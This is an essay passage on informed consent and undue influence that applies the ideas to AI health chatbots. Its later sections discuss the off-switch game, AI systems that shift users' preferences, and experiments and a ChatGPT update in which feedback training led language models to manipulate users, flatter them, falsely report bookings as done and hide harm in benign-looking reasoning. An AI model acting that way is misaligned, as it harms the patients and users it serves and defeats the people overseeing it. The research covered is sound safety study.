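Judges speak of "undue" influence but say little about what makes it undue. *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), by the bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, distinguishes persuasion, coercion and manipulation. Persuasion is an appeal to reasons that the other person freely accepts as her own. The gardener's doctor is persuading her if he says, "A stroke could end your gardening too, and these tablets make one less likely." Coercion is a credible threat of harm so severe that the person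 cannot resist acting to avoid it, as in "If you stop taking them, I'll tell the council you can't live alone." Manipulation covers the remaining cases, in which someone changes a person's options without coercion, or changes how she sees them by some means other than reasons. "Patients who love their grandchildren take their tablets" is manipulative because it gives her no information about the tablets and works by making her feel guilty.

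In their view, coercion always takes control away from the patient and persuasion never does. Manipulation takes away control to varying degrees, because it ranges from easy to nearly impossible to resist. A consent can therefore still be the patient's own after a little manipulation, but someone has to judge how much was too much.

Daniel Susser and colleagues later defined manipulation more narrowly, as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. Secrecy does seem important, because a patient cannot defend herself against influence she does not notice. But *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) notes that the philosopher Michael Klenk disputes that manipulation must be covert, and the remark about grandchildren suggests that he is right. The gardener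 may see that the doctor is playing on her guilt and still feel guilty.

Both definitions also require the manipulator to intend the influence, which is awkward for AI, since it is unclear whether a language model intends anything. El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google, avoid the problem by classifying what a system produces. They start with outputs that are likely to shape, reinforce or change people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Such an output is rationally persuasive if it works by giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it exploits cognitive biases or mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. (They use "persuasion" as an umbrella term for both, so their "rational persuasion" is close to what Faden and Beauchamp simply call persuasion.)

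They concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. A fitness coach may cite good research and shame the client about their body in the same session. Selective information is even harder to classify. An AI system could tell the gardener ten true things about strokes and nothing about falls, and someone who checked each message separately would find only relevant facts. Only someone who read the whole conversation and knew what it left out would notice the fault.

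### Asking again after a refusal

In *AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine*, Allen, Earp and Wilkinson (2025) ask whether a chatbot that explains treatment to young patients should also try to change the minds of those who refuse it. Their argument concerns patients who have capacity. In England, these are 16- and 17-year-olds, whom the law presumes to have capacity, and younger patients who are mature enough to understand the decision.

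They put great weight on timing. While a patient is deciding, a doctor can persuade her by explaining the benefits and risks, answering her worries and encouraging her to think again. Once a competent adult has made an informed refusal, they say, doctors do not normally prompt her to reconsider, because that would undermine her autonomy. If the subject comes up again, it is usually because she raises it or something has changed. Prompting a young person with capacity after she has refused may be worse, because hospital staff have so much power over her.

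An AI system makes this more troubling because, unlike a doctor, it does not run out of time and can repeat the prompt without limit. A chatbot could carry on until the patient gave in "through persistence rather than reason", adapting each new attempt to her last reply. Allen and colleagues conclude that repeated prompting after a decision would probably be coercion. They do not want to exclude chatbots from paediatrics, because consent discussions are already often hurried and badly understood, which also undermines young patients' choices. Instead, they offer design principles for reducing the risks.

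"Coercion" seems to be the wrong word, though. Allen and colleagues define it as the use of threats or force, and "Would you like to think again about the operation?" contains neither, even the fortieth time. A message would be close to coercive if it kept reminding a competent child that, in England, her parents or a court can override her refusal if the treatment is in her best interests. Without something of that kind, manipulation is the better label, and Allen and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that persistent messaging could amount to it. The fortieth prompt gives the patient no new reason to consider and works by making refusal tiresome.

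Older English law gives some support for calling this kind of pressure coercion. In an 1886 case about a will, a judge said that talking at a dying person until she gives in for the sake of quiet is coercion, even without violence. Butler-Sloss quoted him in *Re T*, but she also said that the cases on wills do not govern consent to treatment. Lord Donaldson's test may be enough without them. A patient who agrees to surgery so that the messages will stop is saying yes for a quiet life, so under that test her consent may be invalid whether or not the pressure is called coercion.

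The distinction between coercion and manipulation still matters, because coercion rules out valid consent, while manipulation can be easy or hard to resist. A monthly reminder that the patient can switch off is a nuisance, but nightly messages from an app she needs to book appointments are much harder to avoid.

The line between before and after a refusal also looks too sharp. Lord Donaldson said that doctors may try to persuade a capable patient to change her refusal. When Butler-Sloss ruled in Ms B's favour, she added, diffidently, that Ms B would have a lot to offer the community if she reconsidered. Since some patients change their minds, asking once, respectfully, whether a refusal still stands hardly infringes the patient's autonomy.

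Allen and colleagues make a stronger case about repetition, particularly if the system asks again only after a refusal. Suppose each prompt has a 5% chance of reaching a patient when she is in a mood to agree, independently of the others. After 20 prompts, the chance that she has agreed at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, even if each prompt is easy to resist. A system designed only to keep its records up to date would ask patients who had accepted surgery whether they wanted to reconsider just as often as it asked those who had refused.

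### When the wish itself has changed

All these tests apply to a decision at the time the patient makes it. Suppose the gardener starts using a health app that greets her every morning, praises her when her blood pressure is good and changes the subject when she mentions her beans. After a year she cares more about her readings than about the garden. At her next check-up the doctor remembers what she used to say and offers to stop the tablets, and she declines. She understands what they do and has heard about the risk of falling. Nobody is pressing her, and she sincerely wants to keep taking them.

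She meets the criteria of capacity, information and voluntariness. Staughton's test does not help either, because it depends on whether influence has made a patient depart from her own wishes, and she is following hers, which the app has changed. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that long conversations allow influence in small and sometimes unnoticeable steps, but their definition of manipulation may not cover the app, because praise for a good reading misrepresents nothing and a single "well done" scarcely degrades anyone's judgement.

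Courts have good reason not to look further back, at how a patient's values were formed. The first judge in *Re T* said that Miss T's mother had "incarcerated" her in her faith during her early teens, but the Court of Appeal found undue influence because of what happened in hospital. A committed adult Witness with the same childhood could have refused blood, and doctors would have had to obey. Everyone's values come from somewhere, so a judge who could disregard badly formed ones could disregard almost anyone's. This restraint protects religious minorities from judges, but it also lets app makers influence what people want with little interference from the law of consent.

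Some philosophers judge whether a change in someone's preferences is legitimate by asking whether the person could endorse the process that produced it. John Christman argued in 1991 that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it, provided that nothing impaired her ability to reflect. This gives the right answer about ordinary persuasion. If the gardener keeps taking her tablets because she has learnt that strokes disable people, she can look back at what changed her mind and approve of it.

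What she would say about the app is less clear. A year ago, the thought of a program making her less fond of her garden might have appalled her, but today she may hear the whole story and not mind, because her readings now seem more important to her. Christman's proviso does not settle the matter, since a slow and pleasant change can leave someone perfectly able to reflect. Her earlier judgment cannot simply decide it either, because people often come to care about things they could not have appreciated beforehand, such as a grandchild, and she would have vetoed some of those changes too.

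Another approach is to examine what shaped the preference. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when it shifts, without the person noticing, to fit what is available. A patient who no longer wants to walk to the shops because nobody ever offered her physiotherapy may have an adaptive preference. If so, her contentment is poor evidence that her care is good.

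But adapting to illness is often what we would hope for. The dialysis patients whose moods were about as good as those of healthy people may well have adjusted what they wanted to what they could do. Elizabeth Barnes has objected that if we dismiss disabled people's satisfaction with their lives as adaptive, we assume that disability is bad for them, and then nothing they say can count against that assumption. A doctor could explain away any answer this way. Elster's idea also fits the gardener poorly, since she could have kept gardening all along.

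A third approach is to wait and see whether the person is glad afterwards. The spinal surgeon in Ms B's case knew of several patients who had asked to die soon after their injuries and were later grateful that doctors had ignored them. Anyone in Ms B's position would want to hear this, but the evidence comes only from survivors, because nobody can ask the patients whose refusals doctors obeyed. Also, none of the patients in the surgeon's study had gone home still dependent on a ventilator, as Ms B would have done.

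A patient can also be glad to be alive without approving of what the doctors did. In 1973 a gas explosion in Texas burned about two-thirds of Dax Cowart's body and blinded him. Doctors treated him for more than a year while he begged them to stop. He later became a lawyer, married and said he was happy, but he maintained for the rest of his life that the doctors should have let him refuse treatment.

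Approval in hindsight is even weaker evidence in cases of preference shaping, because the same influence can produce both the new preference and the approval. A patient who has come to love good readings because of an app will probably be grateful to the app. Carroll and colleagues faced a similar difficulty when they tried to define alignment for people whose preferences change.

Christman's account is probably the most useful of these to a doctor, because it suggests a question to ask the patient while she can still answer. The doctor can remind the gardener of what she said a year ago, tell her what the app was designed to reward, and ask whether she minds. If she is dismayed, the doctor has reason to doubt that her new priorities are her own. If she doesn't mind, she may have good reasons for those priorities, or the app may have influenced her so thoroughly that she no longer objects,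 and the doctor can't tell which from her answer alone.

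## How does influence change what a patient's answer reveals?

When the gardener tells her doctor that she wants to keep taking her tablets, the doctor can't tell from her answer alone whether an app gave her the wish. A clinic that asks many patients the same question can sometimes learn more, because some kinds of influence detectably change how many people accept or refuse, while others don't. The difference is easiest to see with invented figures.

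### A hundred patients and one operation

Suppose a surgeon offers a knee operation to 100 patients. It suits the goals of 60 of them, for instance because they want to walk further and will put up with months of recovery. The other 40 would, all things considered, rather keep their sore knees. The surgeon can't tell which patients it suits, so she explains the operation and asks each patient whether they want it, without pressing anyone. Because patients sometimes misjudge their own interests, only 90% of the 60 accept, and 20% of the other 40 also accept.

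That makes 62 acceptances, 8 of them from unsuited patients, and 38 refusals, 32 of them from unsuited patients. Before the surgeon asks, any given patient has a 40% chance of being unsuited. A refusal raises it to 84%:

P(unsuited | refuses) = (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.32 / 0.38 ≈ 0.84

An acceptance lowers it to 8 in 62, or about 13%.

We can measure the value of asking by scoring each operation on a suited patient +10, each operation on an unsuited patient −10, and each knee left alone 0. Operating on everybody scores 2 points per patient. Asking first scores 4.6, and a surgeon who always knew which patients were suited would score 6. The whole gain of 2.6 points comes from the refusals, which spare 32 people a bad operation but cause 6 to miss a good one. In practice, the stakes are seldom so even, because a patient who wrongly refuses can often come back next year, but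 surgery can't be undone. A heavier penalty for unsuitable operations would make the refusals worth even more.

### Persuading the people who refuse

In Case A, an adviser, human or machine, persuades half of the refusers to accept, perhaps through guilt or persistence, without regard to whether the operation suits them. Three suited patients and 16 unsuited ones change their answers. Of the 19 refusals that remain, 16 come from unsuited patients, which is still 84%, so a surgeon who looked only at the refusals would find nothing wrong. The harm is among the acceptances, where about 30% (24 of 81) now come from unsuited patients, and the score falls to 3.3.

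Each further refusal that the adviser converts at random lowers the score by the same amount on average. If the adviser converts a fraction f of them, the score is 4.6 − 2.6f. If the adviser converts every refusal, the score falls to 2, which is what the surgeon would have scored by never asking. She would have 100 signed consent forms but could not tell from them which patients wanted the operation.

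An honest adviser also reduces the number of refusals, but makes each remaining refusal a stronger sign that the patient is unsuited. Suppose the adviser finds out why people refuse and corrects their factual mistakes, such as a belief that recovery takes two years. As a result, 80% of the suited patients who had refused now accept, and no one else's answer changes (Case B). About 96% of refusals now come from unsuited patients, and the score rises to 5.08.

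| | Suited patients who accept | Unsuited patients who accept | Refusals | Share of refusals from unsuited patients | Share of acceptances from unsuited patients | Score per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking, no influence | 54 | 8 | 38 | 84% | 13% | 4.6 |
| Half of all refusals converted (Case A) | 57 | 24 | 19 | 84% | 30% | 3.3 |
| Most mistaken refusals corrected (Case B) | 58.8 | 8 | 33.2 | 96% | 12% | 5.08 |
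| Every refusal converted | 60 | 40 | 0 | – | 40% | 2 |

Real information should also put off some of the eight people who accept by mistake, as it did the men with prostate disease who lost interest in surgery once they knew how it might affect their sex lives. If honest advice corrected 80% of those mistakes as well, the score would reach 5.72. An adviser whose information only ever changes refusals into acceptances is therefore somewhat suspect.

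A clinic could detect the indiscriminate adviser. It might notice that refusals had halved, although a sudden fall could also mean that its patients had been badly misinformed before. Following up with patients would show which explanation was right. A year later, 30% of those who had the operation would find that it had not done what they wanted, compared with 12% of those who had it after honest advice.

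### Changing what patients want

Follow-up doesn't help if the adviser changes what patients care about (Case C), because they will judge the operation by their new priorities. Suppose that after many pleasant conversations, half of the 40 unsuited patients come to care more about long walks and less about a lost summer. The operation now suits 80 people, who answer as suited patients do. Across all the patients, 76 accept and 24 refuse, all sincerely. A clinic that had 80 suited patients from the start would get the same numbers, so we can't tell the two clinics apart by counting answers.

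The clinic's score depends on whether one uses the patients' current goals or their original ones. It scores 6.8 by their current goals, which is better than honest advice achieved and better even than the 6 a mind-reading surgeon could have achieved for the patients as they first came in. It scores 3.2 by their original goals, slightly worse than the adviser who wore people down.

Comparing patients' goals before and after would show that 20 patients' goals had changed, but not whether that was a problem. The figures would be the same if a physiotherapist had encouraged 20 frightened patients until they cared about walking again. The two cases differ in how the goals changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about moral judgements that people give to AI developers and later revise.

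### The off-switch game

Researchers in AI safety have used much the same arithmetic to explain why a machine might let people overrule it. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes instead designing the machine to pursue the human's interests while leaving it unsure what those interests are.

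Their game has one human and one robot. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human, U, may be positive or negative. It can act at once and bypass her, it can switch itself off, which is worth 0, or it can propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or presses the switch. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two options, is

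Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

where E stands for the average over everything the robot considers possible, and π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U to her.

Suppose the action is the knee operation, so that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. If the patient always knows her own interests, she will allow the operation only when it is good for her, so waiting has an expected value of 6 and the robot gains 4 by deferring to her. Her decision is useful in the same way as a free and accurate medical test. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human this gain is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out to be either good or bad.

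Patients who make mistakes weaken this argument without destroying it. With the error rates in the example the gain is 2.6, and asking would still be no worse than operating on everybody even if 32 of the 60 suited patients wrongly refused. But the gain also depends on the robot's confidence. If the operation suited 95 patients in 100 and people made errors at the same rates, only about 30% of refusals would come from unsuited patients. Operating on everyone would score 9 and asking 8.45, so a machine built purely to maximise the score would stop asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which had better not offer the child a big red off switch. For one common model of human error, in which people mostly go wrong when little is at stake, they derive the condition exactly:

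Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

The robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The slope π′ measures how quickly the human's approval rises with U, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is the better choice when the robot is unsure and her answers track her interests, but not when it is confident and her answers are erratic. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of belief and error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

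The duty to defer is much less conditional in the law of consent. Ms B's refusal bound her doctors however sure they were that she was wrong, whereas the robot has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this as a trade-off for designers, since a machine with too much confidence will be hard to correct and one with too little will not be much use.

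So far, the human's choice depends on U and on her own errors, and the robot only tells her what it proposes and waits. If the robot can influence her choice, π is partly the robot's doing, and the argument loses its basis. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider the extreme case of a human who approves with some fixed probability p, whatever the action is worth to her. Waiting is then worth p × E[U], which is never more than the better of acting at once and switching off. If a patient decided on the operation by tossing a coin, asking her would be worth 1, while operating without asking is worth 2. If an adviser can persuade anyone, p = 1 and asking is worth exactly as much as not asking, even though an onlooker would still see a machine propose an operation, wait and receive permission.

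A robot that maximised U would have no reason to convert refusals at random, because doing so lowers its own score from 4.6 to 3.3. It would do better to correct mistakes and leave the other refusals alone. The danger comes from machines that differ from the robot in the game. For example, a machine trained to win approval gains from every refusal it converts. The game also fixes U before the robot moves. A robot that could change the patient's ends, and that judged its work by the ends she finished with, would prefer the 6.8 points of Case C to any score it could get through honest advice.

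Machines may also avoid asking. Armstrong and colleagues trained a simulated version of their career-seeking child in a setting where both parents were certain to answer "doctor", the career with the smaller reward. The child's goal remained formally undecided until it asked, and it learned never to ask. It pursued the larger reward for banking instead and credited itself with 4.9 points, although its true score was −0.1. A medical system that could choose whom to consult might likewise avoid consulting patients it expected to refuse.

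The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a user knows which of two operating systems her computer runs, and her AI assistant knows which of the two a piece of code was written for. An assistant that always asks before running the code averages 1 point. An assistant that asks only about code for the newer system averages 1.75. It runs code for the older system without asking, because that code does little harm on the wrong system. So not asking can be best even when the human is perfectly rational and the human and the assistant want the same thing.

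Doctors and patients divide their knowledge in a similar way, since the patient knows what she wants and the doctor can read the scan. Garber and colleagues also prove that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, the human can safely make every decision. This comes close to a mathematical case for informed consent, but it assumes full communication. When communication is limited, adding more sometimes makes the best assistant defer to the human less. The model also assumes that the human and the assistant share a goal, so neither has a reason to mislead the other.

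### Aligning a machine with someone who changes

Carroll and colleagues drop the assumption that a person's ends stay fixed. The usual mathematical model of a decision-making machine has states of the world, actions, and a reward for each step. They add a "cognitive state", which covers whatever affects how the person evaluates things, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both the world and the cognitive state, and the same event can earn different rewards under different cognitive states. If the adviser has changed a patient's ends, the knee operation is worth −10 under the old state and +10 under the new one. The model has no rule for choosing between the two values.

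In one of their examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than continually urging her to eat well. Alice would then be truly satisfied, but in a way that might have horrified her when she first asked for help.

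The eight notions of alignment that Carroll and colleagues compare differ mainly in whose judgement counts.

| Notion of alignment | Whose judgement counts | Fault that Carroll and colleagues find |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment, as she then is | Influence pays if later approval outweighs early objections |
| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back | Any influence is acceptable if she ends up approving |
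| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock her into her first ends, or push her into a life she comes to dislike |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the machine | The machine can't help her improve on that course, and may still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the machine leaves the development of her ends unchanged | Often only inaction qualifies |
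| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Some influence pays at once, and the machine plans poorly |
| Privileged reward | One version of her ends that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still lead her away from it |
| ParetoUD (Pareto unambiguous desirability) | Every version of her that could come about, all of whom must find the machine at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

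Real-time reward can give a system an incentive to change a person's preferences, though it sounds the most natural option because the person living through a moment seems the right judge of it. Carroll and colleagues test it on Bob, whom a recommender system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first dose of conspiracy content at −100 but, once converted, rates each further dose at +100, so the system comes out ahead from the third dose onwards. A shorter planning horizon would remove that incentive but leave others, such as the incentive to show clickbait. Clickbait earns reward immediately, and only a system that looks further ahead can account for the trust it loses.

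Following the person's initial goals would protect Bob but fail Derek, a character Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he has never pursued it and would hate the life if he did. An AI that served this ambition would persuade him to become a poet and keep him in that life even though he was miserable.

Medicine already uses several of these standards. A competent patient's current refusal binds her doctors, which resembles real-time reward. A refusal she wrote years ago gives authority to her earlier preferences. The spinal surgeon who told the judge in Ms B's case about grateful survivors was appealing to the preferences she might eventually have. Courts and doctors choose among these standards case by case, without having to write one formula for a machine to maximise.

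Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD as a way to avoid choosing between a person's different selves. Under ParetoUD, influence is allowed as long as every version of the person would rather have the machine than not. This is a very strict rule when applied to the knee operation. If the adviser could have talked one of the 60 patients who want the operation and would benefit from it into dreading surgery, a hypothetical version of that patient would object, and that objection is enough to rule out the adviser. The more ways a machine can change people, the more versions of them have to agree, so an extremely persuasive adviser might not be allowed to help anybody.

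Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the criterion is conservative. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that inaction always passes the test and would probably be the usual recommendation in practice. It also argues that designers must judge which changes in preference are good. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reports that Kanwal and Tran (2026) go further and treat alignment itself as the problem of "regulating how AI systems influence the evolution of human preferences". The mathematics can't determine which changes are good. Carroll and colleagues point out that attaching a new story to the same numbers can make objectionable influence look welcome. The physiotherapist and the adviser of Case C have the same numbers but different stories, so any objective that scores only those numbers must treat them alike.

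### What would an uninfluenced answer be?

To judge whether a machine has influenced someone, we need an idea of what she would have thought otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare the machine's behavior with an "inaction policy", under which it does nothing. They define influence as any difference from how her goals would have developed under that policy, but concede that inaction can be hard to specify in practice. The knee operation example has the same difficulty. Its figures for patients free of influence, 90% and 20%, came from people who had listened to a surgeon, and the way she described the operation may have influenced them.

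How a doctor describes a treatment can strongly affect a patient's choice. *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982) reports an experiment in which 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians imagined that they had lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiotherapy. Participants found surgery considerably more attractive when the figures gave the chance of living than when they gave the chance of dying, although both carry the same information. The wording influenced physicians as much as it did the patients and students.

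Giving patients both the survival and the mortality figures may not be neutral. In the simulated choices of *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw both figures leaned towards surgery, like those who saw survival alone. A review, *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, describes another experiment in which people found a harsher but more effective treatment less desirable after purely negative wording than after positive or mixed wording. These answers could mean either that mortality figures on their own frighten people unduly or that any mention of survival distracts them from the other information.

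Advocates of "nudging" people towards better choices argue that somebody always has to decide how to present the options. They also argue that people who respond to wording must be irrational, which *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* disputes. This objection has some force in a clinic, where a patient who hears her surgeon dwell on survival may reasonably take it as a hint that the surgeon recommends the operation. Her answer then reveals how much she trusts the surgeon as well as what she wants.

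Patients' answers can shift even when the wording stays the same. In 2013 Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues gave 132 seriously ill patients an advance directive, a document stating what care they would want if they became unable to say. Its three versions differed in which option, if any, was already ticked. According to The Decision Lab's *How defaults increased comfort-oriented end-of-life care by 16%*, 77% of patients kept comfort when it was ticked, 61% chose it when nothing was ticked, and 57% kept prolonging life when that was ticked. Patients remained satisfied with their choices after the researchers told them about the ticks. In a larger trial with 515 patients, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), the ticks again changed patients' choices but not their clinical outcomes.

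Even forms with no option ticked in advance can produce different answers. Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, gave 179 patients with advanced cancer in Shandong one of four versions of a form. Ticking the comfort option in advance doubled the share who chose it, from 16% to 33%. Two versions had no ticks and differed only in which option came first. Oddly, 58% of patients chose to prolong life when comfort was listed first, compared with 37% when it was listed second. Ye and colleagues conclude that order did not affect the general goal of care, and with 43 patients on each of these two forms, chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in twenty. Still, the measured effect of the ticks would be quite different depending on which blank form was used as the baseline. The patients also knew that their answers would not affect their treatment.

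Ye and colleagues infer that these patients had no deep-seated preferences about end-of-life care. Halpern has similarly said that people can't be expected to have settled views on choices they rarely face and find hard to contemplate, according to *Default Options Influence End-Of-Life-Care Preferences* (2013), published by CHIBE, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Some patients may therefore be unable to give an uninfluenced answer, because they had not formed one before being asked.

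Armstrong and colleagues suggest a baseline that a machine could not tamper with. If someone tells a machine to pursue whatever goal will be in an envelope in an hour, it can write the goal itself. If they tell it to pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope had they never switched it on, writing its own goal gains it nothing. For a patient, the equivalent is the answer she would have given if the adviser had never existed. Nobody can observe that answer, but similar patients who had no adviser might provide an estimate. The answer would also reflect any ignorance the adviser could have corrected, so a surgeon who relied on such answers would keep the six mistaken refusals that honest advice mostly corrects, and would score 4.6 when 5.08 was possible.

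It may be more useful to ask how much patients' answers change with the way a choice is presented. In Halpern and colleagues' trial, at most 23% of patients can have chosen to prolong life when comfort was pre-ticked, against 57% when prolonging life was pre-ticked. By subtraction, at least a third would have accepted whichever option was pre-ticked. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that up to two-thirds would have given the same answer on both forms, and their answers are good evidence of what they wanted. But each patient fills in only one form, so her doctor can't tell from it whether she would have answered differently on the other. An adviser who talks to a patient for months can probably influence her more than a pre-ticked box can.

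## Why might an AI system learn to influence the patients it serves?

An AI system can learn to influence patients without anyone deciding that it should, and without the system having anything like a plan. This can happen whenever developers train it on a score that some kinds of influence happen to raise.

### How a score can reward influence

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company, which makes ChatGPT, uses reward signals to rate a model's replies during reinforcement learning. Training then makes highly rated replies more frequent, whatever the reason for the rating.

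Suppose a clinic scores its chatbot 1 when a hesitant patient signs a consent form and 0 when she doesn't. At first, 95% of the chatbot's conversations explain the benefits and risks, and half of those patients sign. The other 5% happen to dwell on how worried the patient's family must be, and 70% of those patients sign. Each month the developers keep the conversations that ended in a signature and train the chatbot to imitate them. The odds of a guilt-inducing conversation after n months are then

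(0.05 / 0.95) × (0.7 / 0.5)ⁿ

These conversations make up about 7% of the total after one month, just over half after nine months and about 98% after 20 months, although nobody programmed the chatbot to use guilt. Managers who look only at signatures will see the signing rate rise from 51% towards 70%, and may conclude that the chatbot has become better at explaining things.

Real training is more complicated, because developers combine several signals and also train models to behave safely. The scoring procedure favours whatever works best among the replies the model happens to try, which is not always manipulation. If a clearer explanation had persuaded 80% of patients, the procedure would have favoured clear explanations.

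A health service could plausibly train a chatbot on patients' satisfaction. The chatbot can earn a good rating by solving a patient's problem or by telling her what she hoped to hear. If the gardener mentions her dizziness, the chatbot could advise her to have her blood pressure measured standing up, which means another appointment. If it says "That's normal, and you're doing brilliantly" instead, the reply is pleasant and she doesn't have to do anything that day. She would rate the conversation long before any fall, so her rating wouldn't reflect the harm.

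If the target is completed consents, every refusal counts as a failure, including the 32 in the knee example that spared people an unsuitable operation. The chatbot could raise its score by correcting a mistaken fear about recovery, but also by leaving out how long recovery takes or by asking again late in the evening when the patient is tired.

A third possible target is the number of tablets taken. Reminders help people who forget, but a patient who has decided to stop lowers the score just as much as a forgetful one. The system might get the gardener to take her tablets again by telling her doctor about the dizziness, so that the doctor can lower the dose. Or it might steer her away from the subject of falls and make her proud of her readings, as the app that changed her priorities did. The second method may well be easier, since it doesn't need the doctor. If the service relies on her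 own reports, the score also rises when she becomes too embarrassed to admit skipping a day.

Training an AI system on patient satisfaction tends to make it agree with patients, while training it on whether they consent to treatment or take their tablets tends to make it persuade them.

### Experiments with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this mechanism on language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its makers had already trained to behave safely. Other language models, rather than real people, played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

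In the first experiments, every simulated user was designed to reward some kind of bad behaviour. In chats resembling therapy, users tempted by drugs or violence liked encouragement, and the model learned to give it within a few rounds of training. With users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead. In a third setting, the model's ticket-booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. A medical chatbot that couldn't find an appointment might similarly ask a patient whether she really needed one.

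Most patients would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to harm themselves. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a group in which only 2% of users would. Each conversation began with background on the user, which suggested that the vulnerable 2% were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in these users and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the background did not mention gullibility. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the paid raters whose opinions developers also use, which makes it harder to exploit their individual weaknesses. A health service's chatbot, by contrast, might have access to the patient's whole medical record.

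The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training often reduced harmful behaviour but did not reliably prevent it. In the therapy chats and in conversations about politics, this filter caught much of the harmful material, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. When users were undecided about a harmful act, the filter missed much of the harm. In the booking experiment, filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the model learned to discourage users from booking. A clinic that filtered out open guilt-tripping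 might likewise end up with a chatbot that gives patients ten true facts about strokes without mentioning falls.

The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning privately before replying. It almost always justified its harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. These notes may not reflect how the model arrived at its replies, so we cannot tell from them whether it intended to manipulate anyone. But a hospital that checked a chatbot's notes for bad intentions might find only concern for the patient, even when the replies were harmful.

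These conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and the researchers concede that some of the simulated ratings were unrealistic. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also behaved worse after the same training. It is unknown how many real patients would reward such replies.

Later work suggests that developers can make a model sycophantic without using thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compares ordinary models with versions trained to sound warmer, using medical exam questions and other tests, and finds the warmer ones less reliable and more sycophantic. This matters for health services, which have good reasons to want a chatbot that sounds kind.

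There is also some evidence from real users. In a 2026 analysis quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked its Claude models for personal guidance. The classifier detected sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. This suggests that sycophancy affects a minority of conversations in ordinary use, although Anthropic was assessing its own product.

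### The ChatGPT update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and it supplied them.

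Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse. This early assessment covers several changes at once, so it does not isolate the effect of the ratings as Williams and colleagues' experiments could, but the ratings did come from real people.

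OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company's routine tests looked good too, though none measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead, largely because users had responded well. Users soon complained, and on 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

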